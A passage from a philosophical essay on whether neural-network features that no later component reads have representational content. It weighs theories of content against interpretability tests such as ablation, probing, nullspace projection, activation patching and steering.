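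The best reply is that a feature has content only relative to a set of inputs, D. Harding treats the whole pattern of activations over D as the main vehicle, and she expects no harm on inputs for which the property is irrelevant. If D includes enough sentences about teams, the network's activations represent genre over D, even though t does nothing after "the keys". If D contains only nouns such as "key" and "cabinet", the same network doesn't represent genre over D. D would be too broad if it included every possible string of text, because almost any direction in a large network probably affects the output on some bizarre input, and hardly any feature would then count as unread. The inputs the network normally receives are a more natural choice, although they can change while the network stays the same.

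Yetman objects to making content relative to a task. A map of Toronto helps to explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other, and dividing it into a separate representation for each journey would lose that explanation. Yetman also imagines a map that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. Correcting the side streets wouldn't help a driver who uses only highways, so by Harding's test the map doesn't misrepresent them for that driver. Most people would say the map is wrong about the side streets whoever is driving. Yetman's objection is a good reason to define the task broadly, but even a broader task gives t no content if t affects none of the outputs.

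### Use without success

Harm to performance is only one sign that a network uses a feature. Yetman describes someone who consistently gets lost because they hold their map the wrong way round. The map guides their behaviour as much as it would anyone else's. Similarly, suppose the two-number network had the score y = −2p. It would usually choose the wrong verb, and setting p to 0 would raise the probability of the right one from 12 percent to 50. By Harding's test, the network wouldn't be using p to perform the task, although p would control every output.

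Harding could reply that the network uses p for a different task, that of choosing the verb that doesn't agree. Her framework also allows a more neutral test. In a modify intervention, the researcher moves the proxies' predictions towards any chosen label, true or false, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Changing p from +1 to −1 would reverse the verb whether the weight was 2 or −2. Changing t would still do nothing, so the conclusion about t doesn't depend on treating use as success.

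A feature can also have a use that never shows in behaviour. Baker and colleagues give the example of neurons that hold something in working memory that turns out not to affect what the animal does next. They allow that such a state can be a representation because the memory system uses it. Harding suggests measuring an intervention's effects at each later layer, partly because back-up mechanisms can hide its effect on the final output. This would detect some internal uses, but it would also detect cases like s = 3t, where something reads t to no purpose. The memory differs from s because it would have affected behaviour if the situation had required it.

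Baker and colleagues note that an effect on behaviour doesn't establish what the content is, which is why the dispute over frogs and toads continues.

### When the reader disappears

If content depends only on present role, t loses its content as soon as an engineer changes its weight from 0.5 to 0, even though nothing about t or its causes has changed. This is the opposite of Millikan's verdict. The content would also vanish and return if the engineer set the weight to 0 and then back to 0.5 between sentences.

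Someone who wants content to explain what the network does now can accept this, because t no longer helps to explain any output. Gradual change is harder for this view to handle. When the weight has fallen to 0.01, removing t still changes the probability of "are" after "the keys", but only by about 0.1 percentage points. Harding says that the threshold for calling something a representation depends on our explanatory interests. That is a reasonable standard for experiments, but if it also determined content, whether t meant anything would depend partly on what researchers wanted to explain.

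A defender could again appeal to dispositions and say that a feature whose reader is only switched off is still disposed to affect the output. But Block's counterfactuals concern changes in stimuli and in the system's other states, not changes in the system itself, and the two can be hard to tell apart in a neural network. Transformers compute new attention weights for each prompt, so a feature that no attention head picks up on one prompt may still be disposed to affect the output on another. Their MLP weights stay the same for every prompt. Suppose an engineer moved t's weight into the hidden state, as a third number that some inputs set to 0.5 and others to 0. On inputs that set it to 0, t would still be disposed to affect the output. If the same 0 were a fixed weight, t would have no such disposition, although the network would be doing the same arithmetic.

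## Content a system has but cannot yet exploit

Theories that tie content to past or present use imply that a feature has no content if nothing has ever read it. The most direct argument against these theories is an analogy with learning. A child who learns to read the contour lines in an atlas doesn't change the atlas, which already showed the heights of the hills. Similarly, when a network begins to use one of its own features, the feature may already have had its content.

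### The argument from learning

Cummins, Blackmon and colleagues (2006), in *Representation and Unexploited Content*, give the argument its standard form. They define unexploited content as content that a representation has but that the system containing it can't currently exploit. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Cognitive science explains some learning as a system's coming to exploit content that its representations already have.
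2. These explanations require the content to be there before the system can exploit it.
3. On a teleosemantic theory, a representation has only the contents that its selected use gives it, so it has none that the system has never been able to exploit.
4. Teleosemantic theories therefore can't support the explanations that cognitive science gives.

The argument is meant to work against every version of teleosemantics, including Millikan's. It would work equally well against theories that base content on present role, since a system that can't yet exploit a content isn't using it now.

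Robert Cummins, whose definition of functions Millikan rejected, had already distinguished the expressive power of a scheme of representation from a particular system's capacity to use it. He did so in *More about Error*, a chapter of his book *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996). For example, English grammar allows speakers to nest clauses inside one another without limit, but people lose track at a depth of about three.

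Another of Cummins's examples is Galileo's use of areas to represent distances. One side of a figure stands for time and the other for speed. If a body moves at a steady 6 metres per second for 4 seconds, the figure is a rectangle with an area of 24, and the body travels 24 metres. If it accelerates steadily from rest to that speed in the same 4 seconds, the figure is a right triangle with an area of 12. If the acceleration varies, the sloping side becomes a curve. The area still equals the distance, but mathematicians could not compare it with other areas using the standard straightedge-and-compass geometry of the time. Cummins describes these figures as representing distances that nobody could yet work out from them.

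Cummins thinks psychologists need the same distinction. Young children make systematic mistakes on arithmetic word problems. Followers of Piaget think the children's representations are too poor to express the problems correctly, while their opponents think the representations are adequate and the children are still learning to exploit them. If a representation had only the content its user could exploit, the opponents' view would make no sense, because the representations would lack any content the children couldn't yet exploit.

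Cummins also objects that theories of selected use reverse the order of explanation. A rat's internal map of a maze helps the rat because the map matches the maze. The map matched the maze before it helped the rat, so its helpfulness can't be what makes it match.

### Representing, indicating and the slotted card

Cummins, Blackmon and colleagues suspect that philosophers have overlooked unexploited content because they confuse representation with indication and tend to think of representation as reference. A warning light that comes on when petrol is low is an indicator, but nobody could learn more about the petrol by studying the light. Nor could anyone work out the street plan of Paris from the name "Paris". A map, by contrast, has parts whose relations match the relations among the streets, so someone who finds a new way to read it can learn more from it. For Cummins, this match makes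 an internal map represent a place.

Cummins's best-known example is a driverless car, which Shea describes in detail in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). A pin sits in a slit that runs the length of a card, and cog wheels on the rear axle pull the card along as the car moves. The pin steers the car to whichever side of centre the slit lies on. If the bends in the slit match the turns of a track and the car starts at the correct place, it reaches the end without hitting the sides.

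The card contains more than the car can use. Suppose that 1 centimetre of card corresponds to 1 metre of track, and that the slit is offset to the right for 3 centimetres and then to the left by the same amount for 1 centimetre. If this offset turns the car 30 degrees per metre, the car will turn 90 degrees right and then 30 degrees left, finishing 60 degrees to the right of its original heading. Anyone could calculate this from the card, but the car responds only to the pin's current position. If an engineer added a device that summed the pin's displacements, the car could keep a lamp pointing in its original direction. If matching is enough for representing, the card already represented the total turn before the engineer added the device.

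The distinction between representing and indicating limits how far the argument applies to the genre direction t. In the two-number network, t is always +1 or −1. Two values match any pair of alternatives equally well, whether news and fiction or long and short. The only specific connection between t and genre is that t varies with genre, which makes it an indicator. So if unexploited content belongs only to representations with structure, a t that nothing has ever read has no content. The argument is more promising for features with many values or parts.

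### Shea's theory

Shea agrees with Cummins that content depends partly on a relation between a state and the world, such as a correlation or a match in structure. But on Shea's theory, the relation provides content only if it helps explain how the system performs its tasks.

In Shea's terms, a task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in varied circumstances. Some process must also have stabilised the outcome, such as natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival, though deliberate design can take the place of these processes.

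Exploitable correlational information is a correlation that holds across a range of cases for a single reason. Shea imagines a shade of green that indicates harmful bacteria on meat and, by coincidence, a toxin in leaves. Someone who learned from bad meat to avoid leaves of that shade would be right only by accident, because the two correlations have different causes.

A correlation between a component of a system and a condition in the world fixes the component's content when it has an "unmediated" role in explaining how the system performs its task through its steps. Shea's example is a toy device that travels along a line to a charging point. One component varies with the device's position, another varies with the charger's location, and the device sets its speed by the difference. If a lamp lights the line from one side, the first component also varies with brightness. But brightness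 helps to explain the device's arrival only because it varies with position, so the component represents position.

By the same reasoning, Shea's theory seems to imply, as Millikan's does, that t in the network with the score y = 2p + 0.5t was about something like the frequency of plural verbs.

A match in structure needs a stronger restriction, since such matches are everywhere. Shea points out that, under some mapping, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London match the towns, mountains and rivers of India. An exploitable structural correspondence is a match between a relation V among vehicles and a relation H among things in the world, where

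- the system's processing is systematically sensitive to V, and
- H and the things it relates matter to the system, given its task functions.

Like a correlation, the match fixes content only if it has an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its tasks.

Shea's main example is the rat's sense of place. Each place cell in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, fires mostly when the rat is at a particular location. As the rat explores, cells for neighbouring locations come to activate one another. Later, activity can spread from cell to cell while the rat stays still, and the rat uses these sequences to choose short routes to food. Here V is activation of one cell after another, and H is nearness in space.

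The rat's brain isn't sensitive to the colour of the place cells, so a match between their colours and the maze would be useless to it. Shea says that if later processing were not sensitive to co-activation, co-activation wouldn't be the basis of an exploitable correspondence either. If the processing then became sensitive to it, the correspondence would become exploitable, even if the place cells and the maze stayed exactly the same. On this theory, an unread structure gets its content through a change elsewhere in the system.

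Shea also accepts that a version of Cummins's car can represent. The car needs a task function, which its designer and a mechanism that sets the pin to match any starting point on the track could together provide. It then exploits the match between distances on the card and distances on the track. But nothing in the original car is sensitive to the sum of the displacements, so for Shea the card doesn't represent the total turn until the engineer adds the device that uses that sum.

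This theory allows some content to come before use. Shea says that if a new place cell joined the rat's network through its links with other cells, it would represent a location because of its position among them, even if no location had ever made it fire. The rat's brain already reads co-activation in general, which is enough to give a new instance of it content. The same reasoning doesn't give content to a t that nothing has ever read, because the network has no general way of reading genre that could be extended to t.

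What the theory implies is less clear for a feature that was once read but no longer is. The theory's condition for correlations includes an explanation of how past outcomes became stable, and the feature may have been part of that explanation. The theory's condition for structure, however, requires the system, as now configured, to be sensitive to the relation.

### Whether learning needs content in advance

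The second premise of the argument from learning is the doubtful one. Shea can accept that something about a state explains why a system could learn to use it, but say that this was information or a match in structure, and that the state gained content only when the system began to use it. On this account, a rat whose brain becomes sensitive to co-activation learns to find short routes because co-activation already matched nearness. It isn't obvious what we would add by saying that co-activation already meant nearness.

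Maps and Galileo's figures are weaker support than they seem for the view that a network's features can have content before the network can use it. People drew them to represent hills and distances, so they had a meaning before any particular reader learned to use them, but nobody drew the directions in a network's activations.

Cummins replies that if the match between an internal map and a maze is the whole explanation, then refusing to call the map a representation until selection has favoured it makes representation irrelevant to the explanation. This is a good objection to a theory on which selection alone turns a match into a representation and this change has no further consequences. But it also weakens the second premise, because an explanation of learning would then need only the match.

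Shea uses content differently, to explain why behaviour succeeds when a representation is correct and fails when it is incorrect. There is nothing of this kind to explain until the behaviour exists. Shea adds that the useful relation needn't exist before learning starts. When engineers train a neural network, its internal states, their correlations with the inputs and their effects on the outputs can all develop together, so this kind of learning doesn't discover content that already existed. In an earlier study, Shea found that training produced clusters in a network's hidden state space, and argued that the clusters represented properties of the samples that had caused them to form.

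### A new output layer on frozen features

Transfer learning is a closer match to what Cummins and colleagues describe. Engineers take a network trained for one task, freeze its weights so that further training can't change them, and train a new output layer for a second task. Any improvement must come from the new layer's use of features the network already had.

Suppose the network has the score y = 2p + 0·t and has never read t. An engineer adds a second output,

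d = b·t

where d is the log-odds that the next sentence contains a date. Dates appear in 88 percent of such sentences in news and 12 percent in fiction, and the two genres are equally common. Training starts with b = 0, so the new output gives every passage a probability of 0.5. The average gradient for b is

½[(0.5 − 0.88) × 1 + (0.5 − 0.12) × (−1)] = −0.38

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises b to 0.038. After many steps, b settles at ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, and the average loss falls from 1 bit to 0.53. Training does not change the value of t for any passage.

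The success of transfer learning shows that the frozen features carried usable information about the new task, which is undisputed. It does not establish that the network represented genre all along and has now learned to use this representation. The calculation depends only on how often dates follow each value of t, so it would come out the same if t varied with genre and meant nothing.

The difficulty becomes sharper if an engineer trains a second new layer on the same t to predict whether the next sentence is longer than 20 words, and this works too. On Shea's theory, t now has one content connected with dates and another connected with length. A supporter of unexploited content would have to say that t had both contents from the beginning, along with one for every other task an engineer might have chosen.

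Untrained networks create a similar problem. Engineers sometimes leave a network's hidden layers at their random initial weights and train only the output layer, which often works fairly well on simple tasks. If a newly trained layer's success showed that the features it reads already had content, random weights would be enough to give features content about almost any simple property of the input.

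Counting only features that a system could easily come to use might help. Shea calls such relations "potentially exploitable" and thinks having many of them may be important for a system. A linear layer can learn to use t in a few steps, but it would presumably never learn from the same network whether a prompt has an even number of letters. However, Shea doesn't use potential exploitability to determine content, because it comes in degrees and may not be well defined. How easily a layer can learn to use t also depends on the learning rate, the number of examples and the kind of layer the engineer adds.

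### Colours and dates in language models

Features with more structure than t support Cummins's side better, and researchers have found several in language models. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, collects examples. In one early model, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" was roughly the vector for "queen". Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to BERT and two related models, and compared the resulting activations with a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to recover the dates of events and the locations of landmarks from two families of models, and found directions along which events lay roughly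 in order of date.

Williams warns against concluding from such a match that the model represents colours or dates. The match could be a coincidence, or a side effect of a match with something else that explains the model's behaviour more directly. Williams therefore requires, as Shea does, that the model exploit the match in a way that explains its success at some task.

It is hard to see what the right sort of task would be for models that deal only with text. Williams discusses a thought experiment by Bender and Koller in which a clever octopus taps an underwater telegraph cable between two islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers one of the islanders in place of the other. Bender and Koller think the octopus knows nothing about the coconuts the islanders mention. Williams concludes that text-based models might still represent things outside the text,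 if they exploit structural correspondences in the right way.

### Errors that come before use

A toy version of the timeline shows what Cummins's side gains from structure. Suppose a network represents the date of an event by

τ = (year − 1950)/50

and uses only the sign of τ, to choose between the older word "wireless" and the newer word "radio". The order of events within each half of the century makes no difference to any output. An engineer then freezes the network and adds a layer that compares two events, A and B:

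s = k(τ_A − τ_B)

If the layer's output s is positive, event A came later. Any positive weight k puts every pair in the right order, so a few labelled examples may be enough to train the layer, which can then order events it has never compared. The network had almost everything needed to order the events before the engineer added the layer, which might suggest that it already represented their order.

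Now suppose the network represents one event with the wrong date. The moon landing of 1969 should have τ = 0.38 but has τ = 0.20, which corresponds to 1960. The new layer therefore places the moon landing before the assassination of President Kennedy in 1963, for which τ = 0.26. The new layer works correctly, and the error was in the frozen features before the layer existed. Cummins thinks we need content that is independent of use to separate bad representations from bad reasoning. If someone misinforms Sherlock Holmes, he will accuse the wrong person even though his reasoning is flawless.

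This is the best argument for unexploited content, but it doesn't quite show that the feature was mistaken before anything read it. Suppose τ tracks how dated a passage's language is, which usually correlates with the date of the event, and passages about the moon landing happen to read like those about events of 1960. Then 0.20 is correct as a measure of style, and a layer trained to judge style could use it without error. This is the second of Williams's alternative explanations. Until some reader uses τ to measure dates or style, nothing seems to make dates the standard for judging it.

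Cummins's own account of error similarly implies that a feature can't misrepresent anything until a system uses it. On that account, a representation is in error when its content doesn't match its target, the thing a system applies it to. Using a representation means applying it to a target, so a feature that nothing uses has no target. It might still have content in Cummins's sense, as an unlabelled map matches some coastline or other.

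### Content from future correction

Buckner instead bases the standard on what a learner would come to track better in the future by correcting its prediction errors. A person's concept of an apple can be about apples even if they sometimes apply it to wax fruit, as long as they can discover and learn from such mistakes. Because the theory doesn't require past success, it might seem able to give content to a feature that nothing has used yet.

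Transfer learning shows how much this depends on later training. While the features are frozen, errors in predicting dates change b but not t, so t doesn't get better at tracking anything. If the engineer unfreezes the network after b has moved away from zero, training will also push t towards whatever predicts dates, even where that differs from genre. If the new task were to predict sentence length instead, training would push t towards length.

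Before an engineer chooses a task, a network has many possible futures. Buckner uses the most likely stable future to determine content, which makes sense for an animal that will go on learning in much the same surroundings. For a network, that future may depend on an engineer's plans. Buckner also grounds content in an agent's own ability to detect when it has represented the world incorrectly, and assigns content to whole agents rather than their parts. A frozen network that never checks its predictions has no such ability, even if an engineer could easily train a new layer to use its features.

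## How to test whether anything reads a feature

Most of these theories make content depend on whether something reads a feature or used to read it. In the two-number network, the weights show that the output reads p but not t, since y = 2p + 0·t. In a real network, researchers usually have to change the feature and look for an effect downstream. They can remove it, replace its value with one from another input, or add to it. Each of these tests can wrongly indicate that a feature is read or that it is unread.

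### Removing one direction

The simplest test removes the direction that a probe has found. If w is a unit vector along that direction, the new state is

h′ = h − (h·w)w

Here h·w is the state's position along w. The new state has position 0 along w and matches the old one in every direction at right angles to w. For a genre probe with weights w = (0, 1), the state h = (1, 1) becomes (1, 0), and the score y stays at 2, as it should.

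But a probe can classify t perfectly without pointing exactly along it. The direction w = (0.6, 0.8) gives news a value of 1.4 or 0.2 and fiction a value of −0.2 or −1.4, so the sign always matches the genre. For a plural subject in a news article, removing this direction gives

h·w = 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4

h′ = (1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12)

y = 2 × 0.16 = 0.32

The removal takes out most of p along with t, so the probability of a plural verb falls from 88 percent to 58 percent. An experimenter who saw this drop would wrongly conclude that the network was using genre. Over all four kinds of passage, the score after the removal is 1.28p − 0.96t, so the test itself has made the verb depend on genre.

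Tilted probes are easy to produce. Emneby and colleagues analyse ridge regression, which fits a linear probe while penalising large weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. When λ is very large, the weights are simply proportional to the covariances. Suppose that 87.5 percent of the examples are plural subjects in news or singular subjects in fiction, in equal numbers, and that the rest are an even mix of the other two kinds. The covariance of p with t is then 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75, while that of t with itself is 1. Weights in the ratio 0.75 to 1 point along (0.6, 0.8).

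A probe fitted without a regularisation penalty can miss the direction the model reads. Every direction has a small covariance with the target by chance, and the fit divides this by the direction's variance, so directions with tiny variance can get large weights. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for birth year to Llama-2-7B's activations for 8,000 names. They then replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. The probe with no penalty fitted the birth years best, but swapping values along its direction left the mean squared error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A well-chosen penalty reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction optimised for the swap itself reduced it to 6.4. The model does use birth year, but a researcher who had only the first probe would have wrongly concluded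 that it doesn't.

Checking what else the removal changed, as Harding's control condition requires, can reveal that the genre probe is tilted. A probe for number would show that p had fallen from 1 to 0.16. The usual control, removing a random direction, wouldn't help much. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction hardly overlaps with p, so removing it does almost nothing, and the tilted direction looks special by comparison.

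Tiwari and colleagues tested the parts of a truth probe separately. In Gemma-2-9B, removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer flipped up to 27 percent of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. Removing the probe's whole direction at once can't distinguish between these kinds of features.

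### Removing a direction without removing the information

Removing a direction leaves any copies of the feature elsewhere in the state intact. If h = (t, t) and a probe uses only the first number, removing the probe's direction leaves (0, t), from which a new probe can recover genre perfectly. Whether the output changes depends on which number the later layers read. Either way, the experimenter hasn't learned how the network would behave without genre information.

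*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing a probe's direction can leave the information the probe detected in the network. Jiang trained 60 small four-layer networks of five designs, including transformers and Mamba, which processes text with a running state instead of attention. The three tasks were saying whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (parity), tracking a series of rearrangements of three objects, and counting how many brackets are open. Jiang fitted a probe for the correct answer, removed its direction and fitted a new probe to what was left. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's.

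On parity and rearrangements, removing the one direction reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9 percent. Something must have been reading the feature, because these networks had to output the property that the probe predicted. Yet many researchers would take such a small drop as a sign that the networks weren't using the feature.

### Removing directions until no linear probe succeeds

One remedy is to repeat the removal. In iterative nullspace projection, researchers fit a linear probe, project out its directions, fit another probe to what remains, and continue until no linear probe does better than guessing. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used this method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) to find out which properties BERT needs for predicting words. They removed each property's directions from BERT's last layer and, for comparison, removed the same number of random directions. BERT's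 word-prediction accuracy was about 94 percent before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy without the property | Accuracy without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
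| Starts of phrases | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Ends of phrases | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The figures for parts of speech are good evidence of use. The figures for dependencies are much weaker evidence, because removing almost any 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations would ruin its performance. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back and retrained the final step, accuracy recovered to 92.7 percent for fine-grained parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for dependencies, so removing the dependency information had probably destroyed other information too.

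Whether a word starts a phrase seems to be a feature that BERT doesn't read. A probe could detect it with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer, yet BERT performed slightly better when this information was removed. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing the property hurt BERT's performance.

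However, in these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Random removals lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points, respectively. The effects are small, but they suggest that BERT makes some use of phrase boundaries when it guesses a word from its context.

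Jiang's networks also looked very different after repeated removal. On the parity and rearrangement tasks, they lost an average of 78 to 98 percent of their advantage over chance in nine of the ten combinations of network design and task, while removing random subspaces of the same size took away at most 4 percent. Two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, lost 71 and 89 percent on parity, compared with 2.4 and 1.3 percent for random subspaces.

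Bracket counting was harder to test because probes could still partly recover the count after Jiang removed 100 of a layer's 128 dimensions, and removing that many random dimensions was also very damaging. Removing 32 dimensions gave a clearer comparison for the transformer, which lost 83 percent, compared with 4 percent when Jiang removed a random subspace.

Even a complete removal can miss a nonlinear reader. In one Mamba network trained on parity, removing 23 directions reduced a new linear probe's accuracy to 51.4 percent (chance is 50), but the network performed as well as before. The answer had to pass through this layer, the network's last, so the output stage was presumably reading parity in a form that linear probes couldn't detect. The earlier example, in which a passage is news exactly when two independent numbers a and b are equal, is an extreme case because no linear probe succeeds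 even at the start. The procedure would stop before removing anything, although the next layer might depend on the product ab.

### Swapping and adding values

Instead of removing a feature's value, researchers can replace it with the value from another input. This is a form of activation patching. To give state h the position that another state, h*, has along a unit vector v, they compute

h′ = h + (h*·v − h·v)v

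Swapping t between news and fiction changes (1, 1) to (1, −1) and leaves y at 2. Unlike removal, a swap keeps t at a value the later layers normally receive. In the network that rescales its state, where y = 2p/√((p² + t²)/2), removing t by setting it to 0 raises the score for a plural subject from 2 to 2.83, whereas a swap correctly shows that real differences in genre never affect the score.

However, swapping doesn't correct the error caused by a tilted direction. For example, two passages with plural subjects, one from news and one from fiction, might have states (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their positions along (0.6, 0.8) are then 1.4 and −0.2. Giving the news passage the fiction passage's position changes its state to (0.04, −0.28) and lowers the score from 2 to 0.08. Replacing the whole state would avoid this error, but it requires pairs of inputs that differ only in genre, and Harding thinks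 these are readily available only in toy settings.

The remaining test, often called steering, adds a multiple of a direction:

h′ = h + αv

Adding any amount to t leaves y at 2. By varying α, researchers can check whether the output changes steadily and in the expected direction. But steering can also produce values that no input would. Suppose a later component computes max(0, t − 3). It outputs 0 for every passage, since t is never above 1, but adding 5 to a t of 1 makes it output 3. The experimenter has found a component that could respond to t but doesn't respond to any difference between real passages.

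### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can cause the same problem even when both inputs are ordinary. Their toy network copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃

The unit h₁ is an unread feature, since a probe can recover x from it but its outgoing weight is 0. The unit h₂ is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

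Swapping values along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which lies midway between h₁ and h₂, can make v seem to carry x. If x is 1 for the original input and 5 for the other, the swap changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be for x = 5. This happens because the swap adds part of the difference in h₁ between the inputs to h₂, which affects the output. Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone leaves the output unchanged.

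Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model is given a sentence in which two people, say Mary and John, go to a shop and John then gives something to someone. It has to supply the name that hasn't been repeated, here "Mary". The researchers used distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction so that swapping values along it changes the output in a chosen way, and found a direction in one MLP that seemed to encode which name came first. Swapping along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent. When they first removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction was only 13.5 percent. Swapping the MLP's entire activation slightly increased the preference for the right name. A direction in the residual stream reversed the preference on average, and still did so after a comparable correction.

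Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that h₃, the unit that determines the toy network's output, would also fail this test. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), includes a part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), that the output weights cancel. Swapping along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, while swapping along the full direction changes it to 5. Wu and colleagues argue that natural activations usually vary partly in directions with no effect downstream, and that this is a fact about the geometry of networks rather than an illusion. They add that the swap in GPT-2's MLP changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure.

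Makelov and colleagues had already replied to some of this. Several components often contribute to one answer, so a component can matter without changing the answer by itself. They accept that one could rotate the toy network's axes so that the network computes its output through v. But in GPT-2, that reading would require the MLP to contain features whose effects almost exactly cancel, and their argument implies that most MLPs in a similar position would contain such pairs. They even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which seems a good reason to doubt that the direction reveals anything the MLP had learned.

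Wu and colleagues are right that the test is too strict to identify the direction a network uses. But their reply doesn't show that anything reads h₁. Its outgoing weight is 0, so changing it alone has no effect, whichever axes we choose. A successful swap along v therefore doesn't show that the network reads every feature that v overlaps with.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for any part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under an intervention. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models and made sure they stayed inactive on every test prompt. One task was to choose a pronoun, and the other was to choose a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In most versions of the pronoun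 task, 81 to 100 percent of the successful swaps that distributed alignment search found in the altered models depended mainly on the planted pathways.

On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far an altered activation is from natural ones did worse than chance at spotting these cases. Liu and Chen had more success by holding later units within their normal ranges and checking whether the effect survived. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on units outside those ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did on the verb task when the search was barred from the main directions carrying the answer. Their check can miss pathways that combine normal values in an abnormal way, so these figures may be too low.

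### Readers that a test misses

Later components can make up for a missing feature. Suppose a network reads t but keeps a copy, t′, in reserve:

y = 2p + 0.5t + 0.5(1 − |t|)t′

Normally |t| is 1, so the copy has no effect. If an experimenter sets t to 0, the copy takes over and the score for a plural subject in news stays at 2.5, so this test doesn't reveal that anything reads t. Changing t to −1 does reveal a reader, because the copy still has no effect and the score falls to 1.5.

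*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that when researchers ablate attention heads in language models, later components partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input. It compares this with zebra finches, in which briefly silencing a song region disrupts singing at once, while a permanent lesion causes only a temporary loss. In a separate example, experimenters briefly silenced the relevant brain area in one hemisphere of mice preparing a movement. Activity there soon recovered, with help from the other hemisphere. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, activity didn't recover before the end of the waiting period. A test of a network may likewise have to disable a feature and its backups together.

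A test can also use the wrong inputs. In the network that reads t only after collective nouns such as "team", suppose one passage in 1,000 has such a subject. A random sample of 500 passages will include no such passage about 61 percent of the time. Averaging can hide the effect even in a large sample, because removing t changes the score by 1 in those passages but by only 0.001 on average. Researchers should therefore look at the largest effects as well as the mean.

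A test can also measure the wrong output. If it looked only at verbs, it would miss that the network uses t to decide when to end a sentence. In a language model, the test should compare the probabilities of all possible next words, including at later positions, because attention can retrieve a feature many positions after an earlier layer wrote it.

### Before calling a feature unread

A researcher first has to decide whether the claim is about a direction or a property. If the claim is that nothing reads the direction t, the test must change t without changing other features, and it doesn't matter whether the network reads a copy of t elsewhere. To claim that the network doesn't use genre at all, the researcher must also remove every copy and show that newly fitted probes, including non-linear ones, can no longer recover genre.

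The test must also be able to detect a reader when there is one. The same swap on p, for example, should change the probability of a plural verb from 88 percent to 12. Without such a comparison, finding no effect may only mean that the intervention was too weak. When Jiang removed one direction from the pretrained Mamba model on parity, performance fell by 0.02 percent. But the model's activations varied no more along that direction than along a random one, so removing it changed them very little.

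The weights are sometimes enough to prove that nothing reads a feature. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations can't affect anything, whatever the input. But Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that all the later components ignore. So the claim that nothing reads a feature in the residual stream usually rests on a failed search for a reader.

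A failed search is evidence that nothing reads the feature only for the kinds of input the researcher sampled. If swapping t has no effect in any of 3,000 randomly chosen passages, the researcher can be 95 percent confident that it would have an effect in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 passages from the same source. But if the sample was all news and fiction, the result is weak evidence about poems or computer code, and it is no evidence about outputs that nobody measured.

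## Why networks carry features that nothing reads

A layer that uses one fact about its input usually receives hundreds of others along with it. Training does little to remove the rest, because removing information that doesn't affect the output doesn't reduce the loss. Properties can stay decodable like this in several ways, some of which produce a feature that nothing reads, and others only a feature with the wrong label.

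### How unused information gets into the activations

A network can copy information forward from its input. Let the first state of a transformer be h = (p, k), where p is the subject's number, as before, and k is +1 if the subject begins with a vowel and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose each layer adds (p, 0) to the stream. After ten layers the state is (11p, k), and a probe for k works as well as it did at the start, although no layer has used k. Brains pass information forward too. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that two photographs produce different responses even in the retina. A decoder that can tell the photographs apart in a later brain area may therefore reveal little about what that area does.

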